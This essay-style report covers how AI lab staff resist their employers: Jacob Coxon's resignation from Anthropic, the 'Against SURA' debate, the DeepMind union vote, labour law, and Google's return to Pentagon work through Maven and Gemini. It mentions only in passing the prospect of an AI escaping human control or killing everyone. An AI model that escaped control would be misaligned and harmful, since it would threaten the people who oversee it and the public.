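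OpenAI's willingness to fire the three safety researchers also suggests a gap in the argument from scarcity. Their skills are rare, but losing them would probably not delay the next model, and a company worried about its revenue can replace them slowly or not at all. Researchers who improve the models have more leverage, but there is less reason to expect them to use it for caution, because many chose the work out of enthusiasm. Some of the most valuable, such as Pachocki and Chen, are executives. They can influence OpenAI's decisions without threatening to leave, and they share responsibility for the pace their colleagues want to slow.

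## Whether to resign in protest or stay and organise

A researcher who thinks a lab is being reckless can quit and say so in public, or stay and try to change what it does. People with the same fears about AI disagree about which is better. They argued over it at length in the autumn of 2026, mostly on the forum LessWrong, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that reached more than 100 million people.

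### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his thread, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

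Coxon was optimistic that companies and countries could coordinate. He thought incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a pace, though preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by urging other lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", but he did not tell them to quit.

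Jacob Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his stock options were due to vest (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so the options were probably worth a lot. Many people in his position would have waited until November to protest. His decision not to wait makes it harder to believe that his warning was a "marketing stunt" for the industry, a charge he denied.

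The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Five days later paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million views, 28 times the figure for the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. The clearest political response came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so Coxon had given an existing ally something to cite rather than winning over an opponent.

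Other researchers had resigned publicly before. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, posted a two-page letter with footnotes. Unlike most of his predecessors, Coxon had the public agreement of colleagues who were staying at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, or making it reliably act as people intend. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because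 of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

Hirschman saw exit and voice reinforce each other in East Germany, and something similar happened here on a much smaller scale. Coxon's departure gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to speak, and their agreement made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a web page promoting a protest on 20 October, quotes Hubinger's estimate.

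Anthropic does not seem to have changed course. According to paddo, Amodei replied that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but set out a plan under which the company would keep building. A public resignation can embarrass an employer that has been denying a problem, but Anthropic had been warning about the same dangers for years and disagreed with Coxon mainly about what to do.

### Influence and replacement

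Staff who resign lose their say in what happens next. A commenter on the LessWrong post *what if ai safety employees unionised* compared resignation to a nuclear bomb because it destroys all of an employee's bargaining power. Managers may make small concessions to avoid losing someone, but they have no reason to once that person has resigned.

The other worry, which Halberstadt (2026) raises in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, is that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a worried researcher turns down an alignment job, it will go to someone just as able who doesn't care whether AI could destroy humanity. That person would probably concentrate on fixing whatever is delaying the current model's release, and neglect research that might help to control a much more powerful one.

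A commenter called RationalElf thought this argument supported the opposite conclusion. If the lab has an equally good replacement, the worried researcher can do something else without leaving it short of people. RationalElf also doubted the premise, having seen labs leave alignment jobs unfilled or give them to weaker candidates. Independent groups such as the evaluator METR need good people too, and they can use only people who care about the risk. Halberstadt agreed that anyone with a better safety job outside a lab should keep it, but replied that an equally skilled replacement could still choose different problems.

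Halberstadt's argument applies to safety researchers much better than it does to Coxon. Whoever takes over Coxon's pretraining work will also make models more capable, whether or not they worry about the consequences. His leaving therefore doesn't make the lab more reckless, and it may delay the lab's work. Halberstadt admitted in a footnote to having no clear-cut answer to why the case for staying would not also justify frontier research.

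### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in AI safety, made the broadest case against quitting in a LessWrong post called "Against SURA", where SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA as the view that companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop even if their rivals continue, and that worried employees should quit whatever their role, even if their company is better than its competitors.

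Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of surviving then depends on Plan C, in which the labs that care most about alignment stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Plan C needs worried people inside those labs. A campaign for resignations would also do the most damage to the labs whose staff are most worried, so it might weaken Anthropic and leave a more careless rival untouched.

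Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is much the same as an openly nationalist race for AI, because both call for the good guys to build the dangerous technology first. He prefers a principle from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly by that standard. If researchers at every lab stay because they consider their own employer the most responsible, no lab loses anyone and the race goes on. Coxon had described this belief at Anthropic.

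Alexander answered with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He considers war evil but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He also would not ask honest people to quit Twitter and leave it to the dishonest. Pace instead compared joining the AI race to a safety company starting to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one.

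At root, the two men disagree about how much it matters who wins. Ukraine's soldiers have a good reason to stay because a Ukrainian victory would be much better than a Russian one. A careful lab's victory is hardly worth working for if a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably kill everyone no matter who built it. But if careful researchers could make it reasonably safe, their leaving could be disastrous. Nobody knows which is true, and Mowshowitz says he is very uncertain. He still thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously do some good, and that reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even Plan C. Coxon's resignation supports him in that it drew public attention, but it is too early to say whether that attention will change policy.

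Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving argues that a lab could stop its frontier training for a while, move the staff involved to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody else stopped. Irving does not think a company would necessarily agree to this more readily than to a plain pause, because managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding.

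### Threatening to leave together

Employees can also pledge to resign only if enough colleagues join them. Suppose 200 researchers would resign over a contract if at least 100 of them went together, but none would go alone. If each decides separately, nobody resigns and the managers see 200 people working as usual. By signing a pledge that takes effect only when it has 100 signatures, they can find out how many would resign before anyone gives up a job. If the company then backs down, they all keep their jobs and influence.

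Halberstadt recommends that anyone who joins a lab say publicly in advance what would make them leave, so that friends can hold them to it, and argues that a resignation coordinated with colleagues would carry much more weight than declining to apply. The OpenAI staff who restored Sam Altman in 2023 showed how well a joint threat to resign can work, but they had job offers from Microsoft and a share sale to protect. Researchers protesting about safety would more often have to give up unvested shares, and a commenter on *what if ai safety employees unionised* struggled to imagine a large fraction of them doing so.

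A union can organise such threats repeatedly, and it can also make more limited demands, such as a say over one project. Its members can put pressure on the company without leaving.

### The DeepMind vote

In May 2026 Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise, the first employees of a frontier lab to do so, according to Lovely. Pay was not their main grievance. One worker told The Guardian that reports of an approaching Pentagon deal had been a particular motive, and another said many colleagues had struggled with what they saw as their complicity in Israel's war in Gaza.

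DeepMind's history gave its staff good reason to distrust promises. When its founders sold the company in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them about twice as much, because Mark Zuckerberg would not guarantee an independent ethics board. Google agreed to the board and to a ban on military use. The board met in 2015 and never again. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google gave them and their staff higher salaries and more stock, and they stayed. Lovely concludes that a promise with nothing to back it up is marketing, and that workers have to make resisting their demands worse for an employer than giving in.

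The union's supporters wanted Google to accept three demands that staff had already made:

- a promise that it would not build technology mainly intended to harm or injure people;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each worker to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

The first demand is surprisingly mild. Google's 2018 AI Principles had a similar test, which might have allowed even Project Maven, and a general permission to use Gemini for classified work would easily pass it. An ethics body could do more if it met regularly and could overrule managers.

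The right to refuse is more practical. The company can still sign whatever contracts it likes, so the objection that employees should not decide military policy largely does not apply. Google can give the work to other staff if only a few people refuse, but it may have nobody suitable to ask if most of a specialised team does. Staff would also have to know what a project is for, and many Google employees did not know this about Maven.

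The vote did not oblige Google to negotiate. If a British employer declines to recognise a union voluntarily, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can impose recognition where enough of the workforce supports it. But recognition imposed this way covers only pay, hours and holidays, so the committee could make Google discuss salaries, which were not the staff's main complaint, but could not make it discuss weapons. Google still had its military contracts in October, when Sofia Liguori resigned over them.

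Even a collective agreement with Google might not bind the company, because British law presumes that such agreements are not legally enforceable unless they say so in writing. Some of the terms can still become part of each worker's own contract, which a court will enforce. A right to refuse certain work could probably be included in contracts this way, but a general promise about weapons would be much harder to turn into a personal right. Organisers who want something Google cannot quietly drop, as it dropped its pledge in 2025, have good reason to prioritise the right to refuse.

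### What American law protects

In the United States, the main law is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects employees who engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. "Concerted" broadly means that employees act together, or that one acts on behalf of others, so an engineer who declines a task purely for reasons of private conscience is unlikely to be protected.

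To be protected, the activity must also concern the workers' interests as employees. The Supreme Court read this requirement broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), which protected a union newsletter that discussed the minimum wage and a state's labour laws. But it added that the connection with employment can become too weak for protection. That may be true of a protest about how a customer uses a product. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board refused to protect two nursing-home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they were acting for the patients. An engineer who protests on behalf of people in Gaza is in a similar position.

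Staff can improve their chances by asking for things that affect their own jobs, such as notice of what their work is for or a transfer without penalty. They would still have trouble getting a say in which customers the company serves. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners but not over the decision to drop the customer. An AI company could make much the same argument about a decision to keep a customer.

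The act also excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement on the employer's behalf in any of several duties, such as hiring, disciplining, assigning work to or responsibly directing other employees. Job title alone does not determine who is a supervisor, so a research lead with a small team might be one while a better-paid scientist who works alone is not. The courts also exclude managers who make company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court treated the university's full-time professors as managers because they largely controlled academic policy.

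These exclusions are a problem for a strategy that relies on star researchers, because the people a lab most wants to keep often run teams or set its research agenda. Junior staff have more legal protection but less leverage. If someone as senior as Jeff Dean had led a walkout at Google, the company could probably have dismissed that person without breaking this law.

### What British law protects

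A different legal test applies to DeepMind's British staff. Strikers usually break their contracts, and their employer could sue the union that organised the strike for its losses. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union if it acts in "contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute". The dispute must be between workers and their own employer, and it must relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, the allocation of work or discipline.

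In 1977, in a case much like DeepMind's, a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v. Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

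DeepMind staff who want a right to refuse projects are asking for almost exactly the term Denning described. A strike for that right might therefore be lawful, while a strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract probably would not be. But the union could not rely too heavily on this, because a later judge, Lord Cross, doubted that a union could turn a political quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding a clause about it. In 1982 Parliament also tightened the definition of a trade dispute, which had required only that the dispute be "connected with" employment. Google could quote the organisers' statements about Gaza and the Pentagon to argue that the dispute was mainly about its customers.

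### Research strikes

The DeepMind organisers said they would consider protests and research strikes if Google refused their demands. According to the Guardian report that Lovely quotes, strikers would hold back significant improvements to Gemini but continue minor updates so that nobody would notice.

The idea suits the work unusually well because promising experiments often fail, so a manager cannot easily tell a striking researcher from an unlucky one. Ordinary users would not notice the strike, but the company could fall behind its rivals within months. Staff would also keep their jobs, their access and perhaps their pay, all of which Coxon gave up.

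Secrecy makes a strike less useful for bargaining, however, because managers who do not know about it cannot make a concession to end it. To bargain, the strikers would have to announce that research was slowing and why, while concealing who was taking part. Even then, Google might not believe them, or might blame the wrong people.

The law gives little protection to workers who refuse only some of their duties. American labour law generally protects employees who stop work altogether, but not those who take full pay while choosing which duties to perform. A British union must hold a ballot and warn the employer before a strike, so it cannot strike in secret, though the notice need not name the people involved. An employer can also refuse to pay for partial work. In *Wiluszynski v. Tower Hamlets* (1989), a London housing officer did all of his job except answer councillors' enquiries. The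 council had warned that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal let it withhold all his pay for the five weeks his refusal lasted.

A strike at one lab would also help its competitors. The effective altruism forum post *unions for ai safety* argues that workers who organise across companies and countries could slow down work or strike at several companies at once. That would deal with substitution better than any single resignation could. But British law forbids sympathy strikes, so the staff of each lab would need a dispute with their own employer. No other frontier lab had unionised when DeepMind's staff voted, and the organisers may not have long to spread the idea. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, describes AI as already eroding the power that tech workers had a few years ago.

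### Whether staff would be more careful than managers

All this assumes that a more powerful workforce would make a lab more cautious. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* replied that workers may not care about safety as much as managers do. The obvious evidence is the OpenAI revolt of 2023, when nearly the whole staff sided with Altman against directors whose complaints were partly about safety. Marks gave further evidence in his response to Coxon, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A union would have to speak for salespeople and product engineers as well as alignment researchers, and most of them own shares that rise in value when the company grows quickly.

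Senior people have kept building despite their concern, though. Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon and carried on. Managers also answer to investors, who can replace them, so they may be less free than their staff to act on their fears. In the discussion of *Unions for AI safety?*, one participant knew of no union that had pushed for going faster. Another pointed out that unions mostly fight over dangers to their own members and much less often over harms such as carbon pollution. But nearly all the tech campaigns since Maven have been about harm to other people, and an AI that escaped human control would threaten the staff too.

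The DeepMind demands are a better guide to what an AI union would do than either of these generalisations. They concern weapons, oversight and conscience, and none of them would slow the development of more capable models. A right to refuse would let a worried researcher avoid that work, but it would not require a majority that wanted to continue to stop. A union could win everything the DeepMind staff asked for without addressing Coxon's complaint.

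The same discussion also raised the possibility that hiring teams would start to filter out safety-minded people if they became known for wanting to slow a company down. British and American law both forbid employers to reject applicants for belonging to a union, but a candidate rejected for favouring a pause in AI development would struggle to use those rules. A lab that screened too strictly would have trouble filling its alignment teams, because fear of the technology draws many people to that work. It could more easily screen its pretraining staff, whose research strike would hurt it most.

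## Why the gains did not last

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after about 5 per cent of its staff signed a letter against it. In April 2026 it signed a much broader Pentagon contract, and by early May only about half of one per cent of staff had objected. In between, Project Maven spread through the US military and Google deleted its promise not to build weapons. Former protesters, labour organisers and Google give different reasons for these changes. Some of the reasons began to apply at different times, so they can be tested against the order of events.

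### Maven after Google

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, badly wanted to work with Google. He hoped its engineers would supply algorithms to recognise objects in drone video, and also a digital map, similar to Google Earth, on which soldiers could see the results. When Google decided to leave, he asked Palantir, whose software he had used in Afghanistan, to build the map. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the programme, told this story to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyse the data, not just display it. But after a six-month trial against other companies, its prototype grew into the Maven Smart System.

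Project Maven continued despite losing two suppliers in about a year. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, the military used the project's algorithms in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended in 2019, then had another company maintain them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft had by then started on similar contracts worth $30 million, and that Amazon joined in 2020 with contracts worth $20 million.

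Maven then grew far beyond drone footage. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an American army corps used it to pass the Ukrainians possible targets, as many as 267 in one day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Poland has also bought it, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*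 (Adamowski, 2026).

Palantir's main contract for the system started at $480 million in May 2024. A year later the Pentagon raised its ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). If the Pentagon spends the full amount, that is about $260 million a year over five years. In 2017 a Google sales executive had expected spending on Maven to reach $250 million a year, though much sooner than it did. Google's managers could now see roughly how much business they had given up.

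The Pentagon's ability to switch suppliers explains very well why the work continued. It explains less well why Google returned to military work, since the company could have left the business to Palantir. Switching can also be slow. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven when the Pentagon turned against the company in 2026, and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, admitted that he could not easily "turn on a few other models".

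### Google's return to defence work

Google's 2018 concession was narrow. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud division, told staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, 2018), but the AI Principles published a week later still allowed other military work. In 2021 Google took on Project Nimbus, whose customers include Israel's defence ministry. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2025) cites a Wired article that described Google as warming to the Pentagon three years after the Maven uproar. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud deal with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). That deal had four suppliers, whereas Google had complained in 2018 that the Pentagon wanted only one for JEDI, an earlier cloud contract.

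None of this clearly broke the pledge on weapons and surveillance, which Google removed on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, *Responsible AI*, the company explained that AI had gone from a niche research topic to a technology as pervasive as mobile phones, and that countries were competing to lead in it. It argued that democracies should win that competition and that companies should work with governments on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post does not name China or Ukraine.

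Google replaced its list of forbidden applications with a promise to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh" the risks. In 2018 that test had been an exception to one of the four bans, and it had not applied to weapons. Senator Edward Markey complained to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the new text contained no guidelines on what the company would refuse to develop.

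Newsio (2025) linked the change to Google's ambition to sell AI to more governments, and Fortune (2025) noted that it came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google's own reasons may be sincere, but they don't explain why it had to drop the ban on weapons, since a company can help democracies lead in AI without building weapons for them. The commercial motive explains the change better, because a supplier with a public list of forbidden uses is at a disadvantage when the customer wants no restrictions.

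Google could do all this alone because it had made its promise to staff on a web page, not in a contract. By contrast, its later promise to Israel not to cut off particular government bodies is part of a contract. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) lists clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers among the ways that companies have adapted to protest. The lack of a binding commitment to staff made the reversal easy, but that had been true since 2018 and cannot explain why Google waited until 2025.

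### A weaker job market

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine spent years trying to unionise tech companies and have written a book about what went wrong. In an interview with Jacobin, they say conditions changed in 2022. Until then, engineers who disliked their employer could easily find another job, so companies offered perks and often tried to live up to their staff's progressive values. Then interest rates rose and employers became less willing to spend. Tan says many executives had also come to blame their workers' unrest on progressive politics, and used layoffs to cut ethics, diversity and content moderation teams. Redwine thinks organising reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025.

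Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) gives a first-hand account of Twitter that shows how layoffs can end a campaign without anyone having to win an argument. Employees had begun a quiet union drive in early 2022. After Elon Musk bought the company, the first round of layoffs cut half the staff and fell heavily on teams where the union had organisers, and the employee directory went offline.

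Google's case is less clear. Its parent company, Alphabet, had 181,269 employees in the autumn of 2024, about 5 per cent fewer than at the end of 2022, according to Newsio. But by early 2026 it had almost 200,000, more than before the cuts, so Google still had enough staff to object. They probably felt less safe doing so. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry and making internal pushback harder.

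Fear of unemployment can explain why an ordinary cloud engineer did not sign a letter, but the explanation is weakest for elite AI researchers, who had the most leverage. Rival labs were bidding so high for them in 2025 that they had less to fear from resigning than anyone at Google in 2018. Yet very few of them left over the Pentagon contract, so something else must have held them back.

Tan also doubts that most tech workers ever had much power to stop a company from making money, because many of them are building future products and a strike does not hurt present profits (Blanc 2026, *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*). Tech staff at The New York Times struck on the day of the 2024 presidential election, with high participation, and nothing major broke. If Tan is right, Google's managers may have overestimated the threat in 2018, when about a dozen people actually resigned. They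 had learned more by 2024, when they fired about 50 protesters without obvious harm to the business.

### Closed forums and fewer protests

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says the company learned from that episode to restrict internal communication. She told Fortune that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that "it is harder to organize internally now." She gives no dates for these changes.

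The Maven protesters had used those forums to find one another, whereas Alex Turner approached colleagues privately in 2026. His petition still filled up within a day or two, so organising was possible, at least within DeepMind. But some staff had not heard of the later letter to Pichai. This is direct evidence that poor communication reduced the number of signatures, but it does not show how many more people would have signed.

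Counts of protests give a rough idea of when activism declined. Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers up to March 2025 and found 153, most commonly leaks and passive internal protests such as petitions. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and had fallen by the early 2020s, which suggests that the decline began before the layoffs, though Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may also have lost interest. Only 22 of the actions concerned war or Palestine. More than two-thirds of these were pro-Palestinian, which leaves at most seven other antiwar actions, too few to show a trend.

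The other main source is an archive of collective actions across the tech industry, kept by Collective Action in Tech, an organising and research project. Abdalla plots the archive's figures for the two companies up to 2023. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) lists 506 actions and marks the project as "put to rest", so a lack of recent entries may mean only that nobody is adding them.

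Emily Mazo, who studies tech labour at Columbia University, told Tech Policy Press that workers organised mostly around outside issues, including government contracts, from about 2014 to 2019. Their employers largely ignored them or retaliated, and from 2019 to 2022 workers turned to their own working conditions. Protest against what companies sold may therefore have weakened while jobs were still plentiful, and union organising may have weakened only later. That would help explain why the decline at Google and Microsoft came before the date Redwine gives for the whole industry.

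### Ukraine and China

Many people in the technology industry came to see defence work more favourably after Russia invaded Ukraine and American software helped a democracy defend itself. Manson calls the war one of several turning points for Maven. She also mentions that former Maven staff returned to the Pentagon under the second Trump administration. Worries about China have had a similar effect, since engineers who think the United States is in an AI arms race may feel that refusing to help the Pentagon gives China an advantage.

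It is hard to tell how much this changed the opinions of Google's staff. No one surveyed the same workers about military contracts before and after the invasion. The fall in signatures could mean that fewer people objected or that more objectors were afraid to say so. Manson adds that companies have let objectors move to parts of the business that do no government work. This satisfied some of them and probably reduced the number of potential signers without changing anyone's opinion.

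The evidence about executives is better. They publicly cited geopolitics when they dropped the pledge, and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, gave staff the same explanation, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Still, Google was already moving back towards defence work in 2021, before the invasion, so the war did not start the return, though it may have made it easier to justify.

### Models with no separate military project

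Those who objected to Maven could point to a particular team and product. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted Gemini, which Google was already building for its other users. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images for doctors may also make it better at reading them for targeting officers. The offer to move objectors to another team is therefore worth much less, because nearly every team working on the model contributes to the military product.

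Google makes this distinction in its revised principles, saying it will consider whether a customer needs "bespoke research and development" or can use technology that is already widely available. A general-purpose model will presumably pass such a review more easily than custom work.

Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February 2026, then signed the general contract for Gemini about two months later. The two decisions make an unusually good comparison because the job market, the state of Google's internal forums and the war in Ukraine were much the same both times, so they cannot explain the different outcomes. The obvious difference is that only the swarm was a distinct weapons project. But the comparison is imperfect, because the contest was worth only $100 million and the government's punishment of Anthropic at the end of February had made refusal look riskier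 by April.

Some separate tasks remain even with a general-purpose model. For instance, Google agreed to help adjust Gemini's safety filters at the government's request, and the engineers who receive those requests could refuse them.

### The employer's choice as an inequality

Most of these explanations can be expressed as changes in one calculation. An employer that cares only about money gives way to its staff when

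D + T + R > V + pL

The left side is the expected cost of ignoring the protesting workers, made up of departures (D), delays to other work (T) and damage to the company's reputation (R). The right side is the expected cost of giving way, where V is the value of the contract, including later work it might lead to, p is the probability that the government punishes a refusal, and L is what the company would lose from that punishment.

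The figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars. They are not estimates of Google's actual costs.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Departures (D) | 60 people at 1 each = 60 | 40 people at 1 each = 40 |
| Delay (T) | 20 | 10 |
| Reputation (R) | 40 | 20 |
| Total cost of ignoring staff | 120 | 70 |
| Contract (V) | 80 | 80 |
| Government retaliation (pL) | 0 | 10 per cent of 2,000 = 200 |
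| Total cost of giving way | 80 | 280 |

In 2018 the company saves $40 million by giving way. In 2026 giving way would lose it $210 million, so it signs the contract. Fewer people are expected to leave in 2026, because other jobs are scarcer and a joint threat is harder to organise. Less work can be delayed because the model already exists, and the company's reputation suffers less because its rivals have signed as well. The contract has the same value in both years to make the effect of the other changes easier to see, although a contract for a general-purpose model is probably worth more than the original Maven deal.

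In this example, either weaker staff pressure or the risk of retaliation would have been enough on its own to change the outcome. Without any threat from the government, the company would still sign in 2026, because signing would cost it $70 million and refusing would cost it $80 million. With the threat, it would sign even if staff pressure were as strong as in 2018, because signing would cost $120 million and refusing $280 million. Pressure that strong would succeed only if managers thought the chance of a $2 billion punishment was below 2 per cent.

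After Anthropic lost its government contracts and was designated a supply-chain risk, Google's managers would have found it hard to dismiss the chance of the same happening to Google. How likely they thought it was is unknown, and they may have wanted the contract anyway. Executives who believe that democracies need the best AI, as Google's say they do, would value a military contract for more than its profit. For them, the threat would have been a convenient argument for something they already meant to do.

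### What the order of events can separate

The table compares the explanations with three events: Google's move back towards defence work by 2021, the removal of its pledge in February 2025, and the Gemini contract of April 2026.

| Explanation | When it began to apply | Return by 2021 | End of the pledge | Gemini contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals took the work | 2019 | Possible | Possible | Possible; Google could cite their contracts |
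| Google could rewrite its promise alone | 2018 | Not needed | Made it possible | Pledge already gone |
| Closed internal forums | After Maven, dates unclear | Possible | Possible | Supported by staff accounts |
| Weaker job market | About 2022 | Too late | Possible | Supported by staff accounts |
| War in Ukraine | 2022 | Too late | Possible | Possible |
| Competition with China | Gradual | Possible | Close to Google's stated reason | Possible |
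| General-purpose models | About 2022 | Too late | Google's stated reason | Supported by the drone contest |
| Retaliation against Anthropic | February 2026 | Too late | Too late | Plausible |

Government retaliation may have had a large effect on the Gemini contract, but it came a year too late to explain why Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Google was already under milder government pressure when it dropped the pledge. In February 2025 it told staff that changes to its diversity programmes were partly a response to Trump's orders to federal contractors, HR Grapevine reported. There is no evidence that the administration also asked it to drop the pledge.

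The effects of the job market, the war in Ukraine and general-purpose models are much harder to separate, because all three changed the industry at around the same time. The drone contest helps to separate their effects on Google's decisions, but nothing similar exists for its staff. The protests may also have helped to provoke the backlash against them. The LPE Project argues that tech workers' organising helped to push executives to the right, and Tan agrees. But organisers have a reason to favour this theory, since it makes their movement important even in defeat, and higher interest rates would have led to layoffs anyway.

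### What the pledge achieved while it lasted

The promise lasted six years and eight months, and it did some good in that time. While it was in force, Maven became much of what the protesters had feared. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps that used Maven to help Ukraine, later agreed that it was a weapons system. Cukor had wanted Google to build Maven's map as well as its algorithms, so without the protest Google's engineers might have built the Maven Smart System themselves. Staff who did not want to work on it did not have to, which was a large part of what they had asked for.

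Google was also more cautious for years afterwards. Beatrice Nolan writes that the revolt made it wary of any project to help the American defence industry, and as late as March 2026 some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because of Maven. Nobody knows which contracts Google would otherwise have sought. Google gave up fairly little by keeping the pledge while its main products had limited military use. It dropped the pledge a little over two years after the release of ChatGPT, when language models were becoming useful to armed forces.

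The protest may also have slowed Maven. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance, claiming that the civilians would have lived if the military had got AI onto its drone feeds sooner. That claim rests on a guess about what an algorithm would have detected, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Any delay was probably modest, since the programme spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest.

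The protests also affected the workers themselves. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that when tech workers protested over social issues, labour activism became more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They think the protests created solidarity among participants and conflict with managers. Some people who lost their jobs over such protests were still organising years later, according to *In These Times*.

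## Whether refusal carries over from weapons contracts to frontier AI

Some of the people who resigned over military AI went on to lobby governments with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has sought a treaty against fully autonomous weapons since 2013. Lab staff who want governments to slow AI development are now trying something similar. They face a similar difficulty, because the worst dangers of frontier AI are mostly a forecast today, as autonomous weapons were when the coalition began.

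### Witnesses against killer robots

AI researchers were early supporters of the campaign against autonomous weapons. By the time Belfield surveyed such campaigns, 4,500 people in AI and robotics had signed a 2015 open letter opposing these weapons. In 2018, engineers whose own employers had taken on military work also began to support the campaign.

Amr Gaber, who helped write the Maven letter, spoke to United Nations delegates in Geneva in August 2018. He told them that more than 4,000 signatures had not been enough to move Google, and that academics, students and outside groups had also helped (Gaber 2018, *Transcript of UN remarks by Amr Gaber at CCW*). He described Project Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and said some engineers working on it had not known what it was. He asked governments to defend whistleblowers publicly.

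Dragonfly also helps explain why workers wanted governments involved. In an email that Belfield quotes, two anonymous Google employees called fighting one dubious project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A treaty could settle the question for every company at once.

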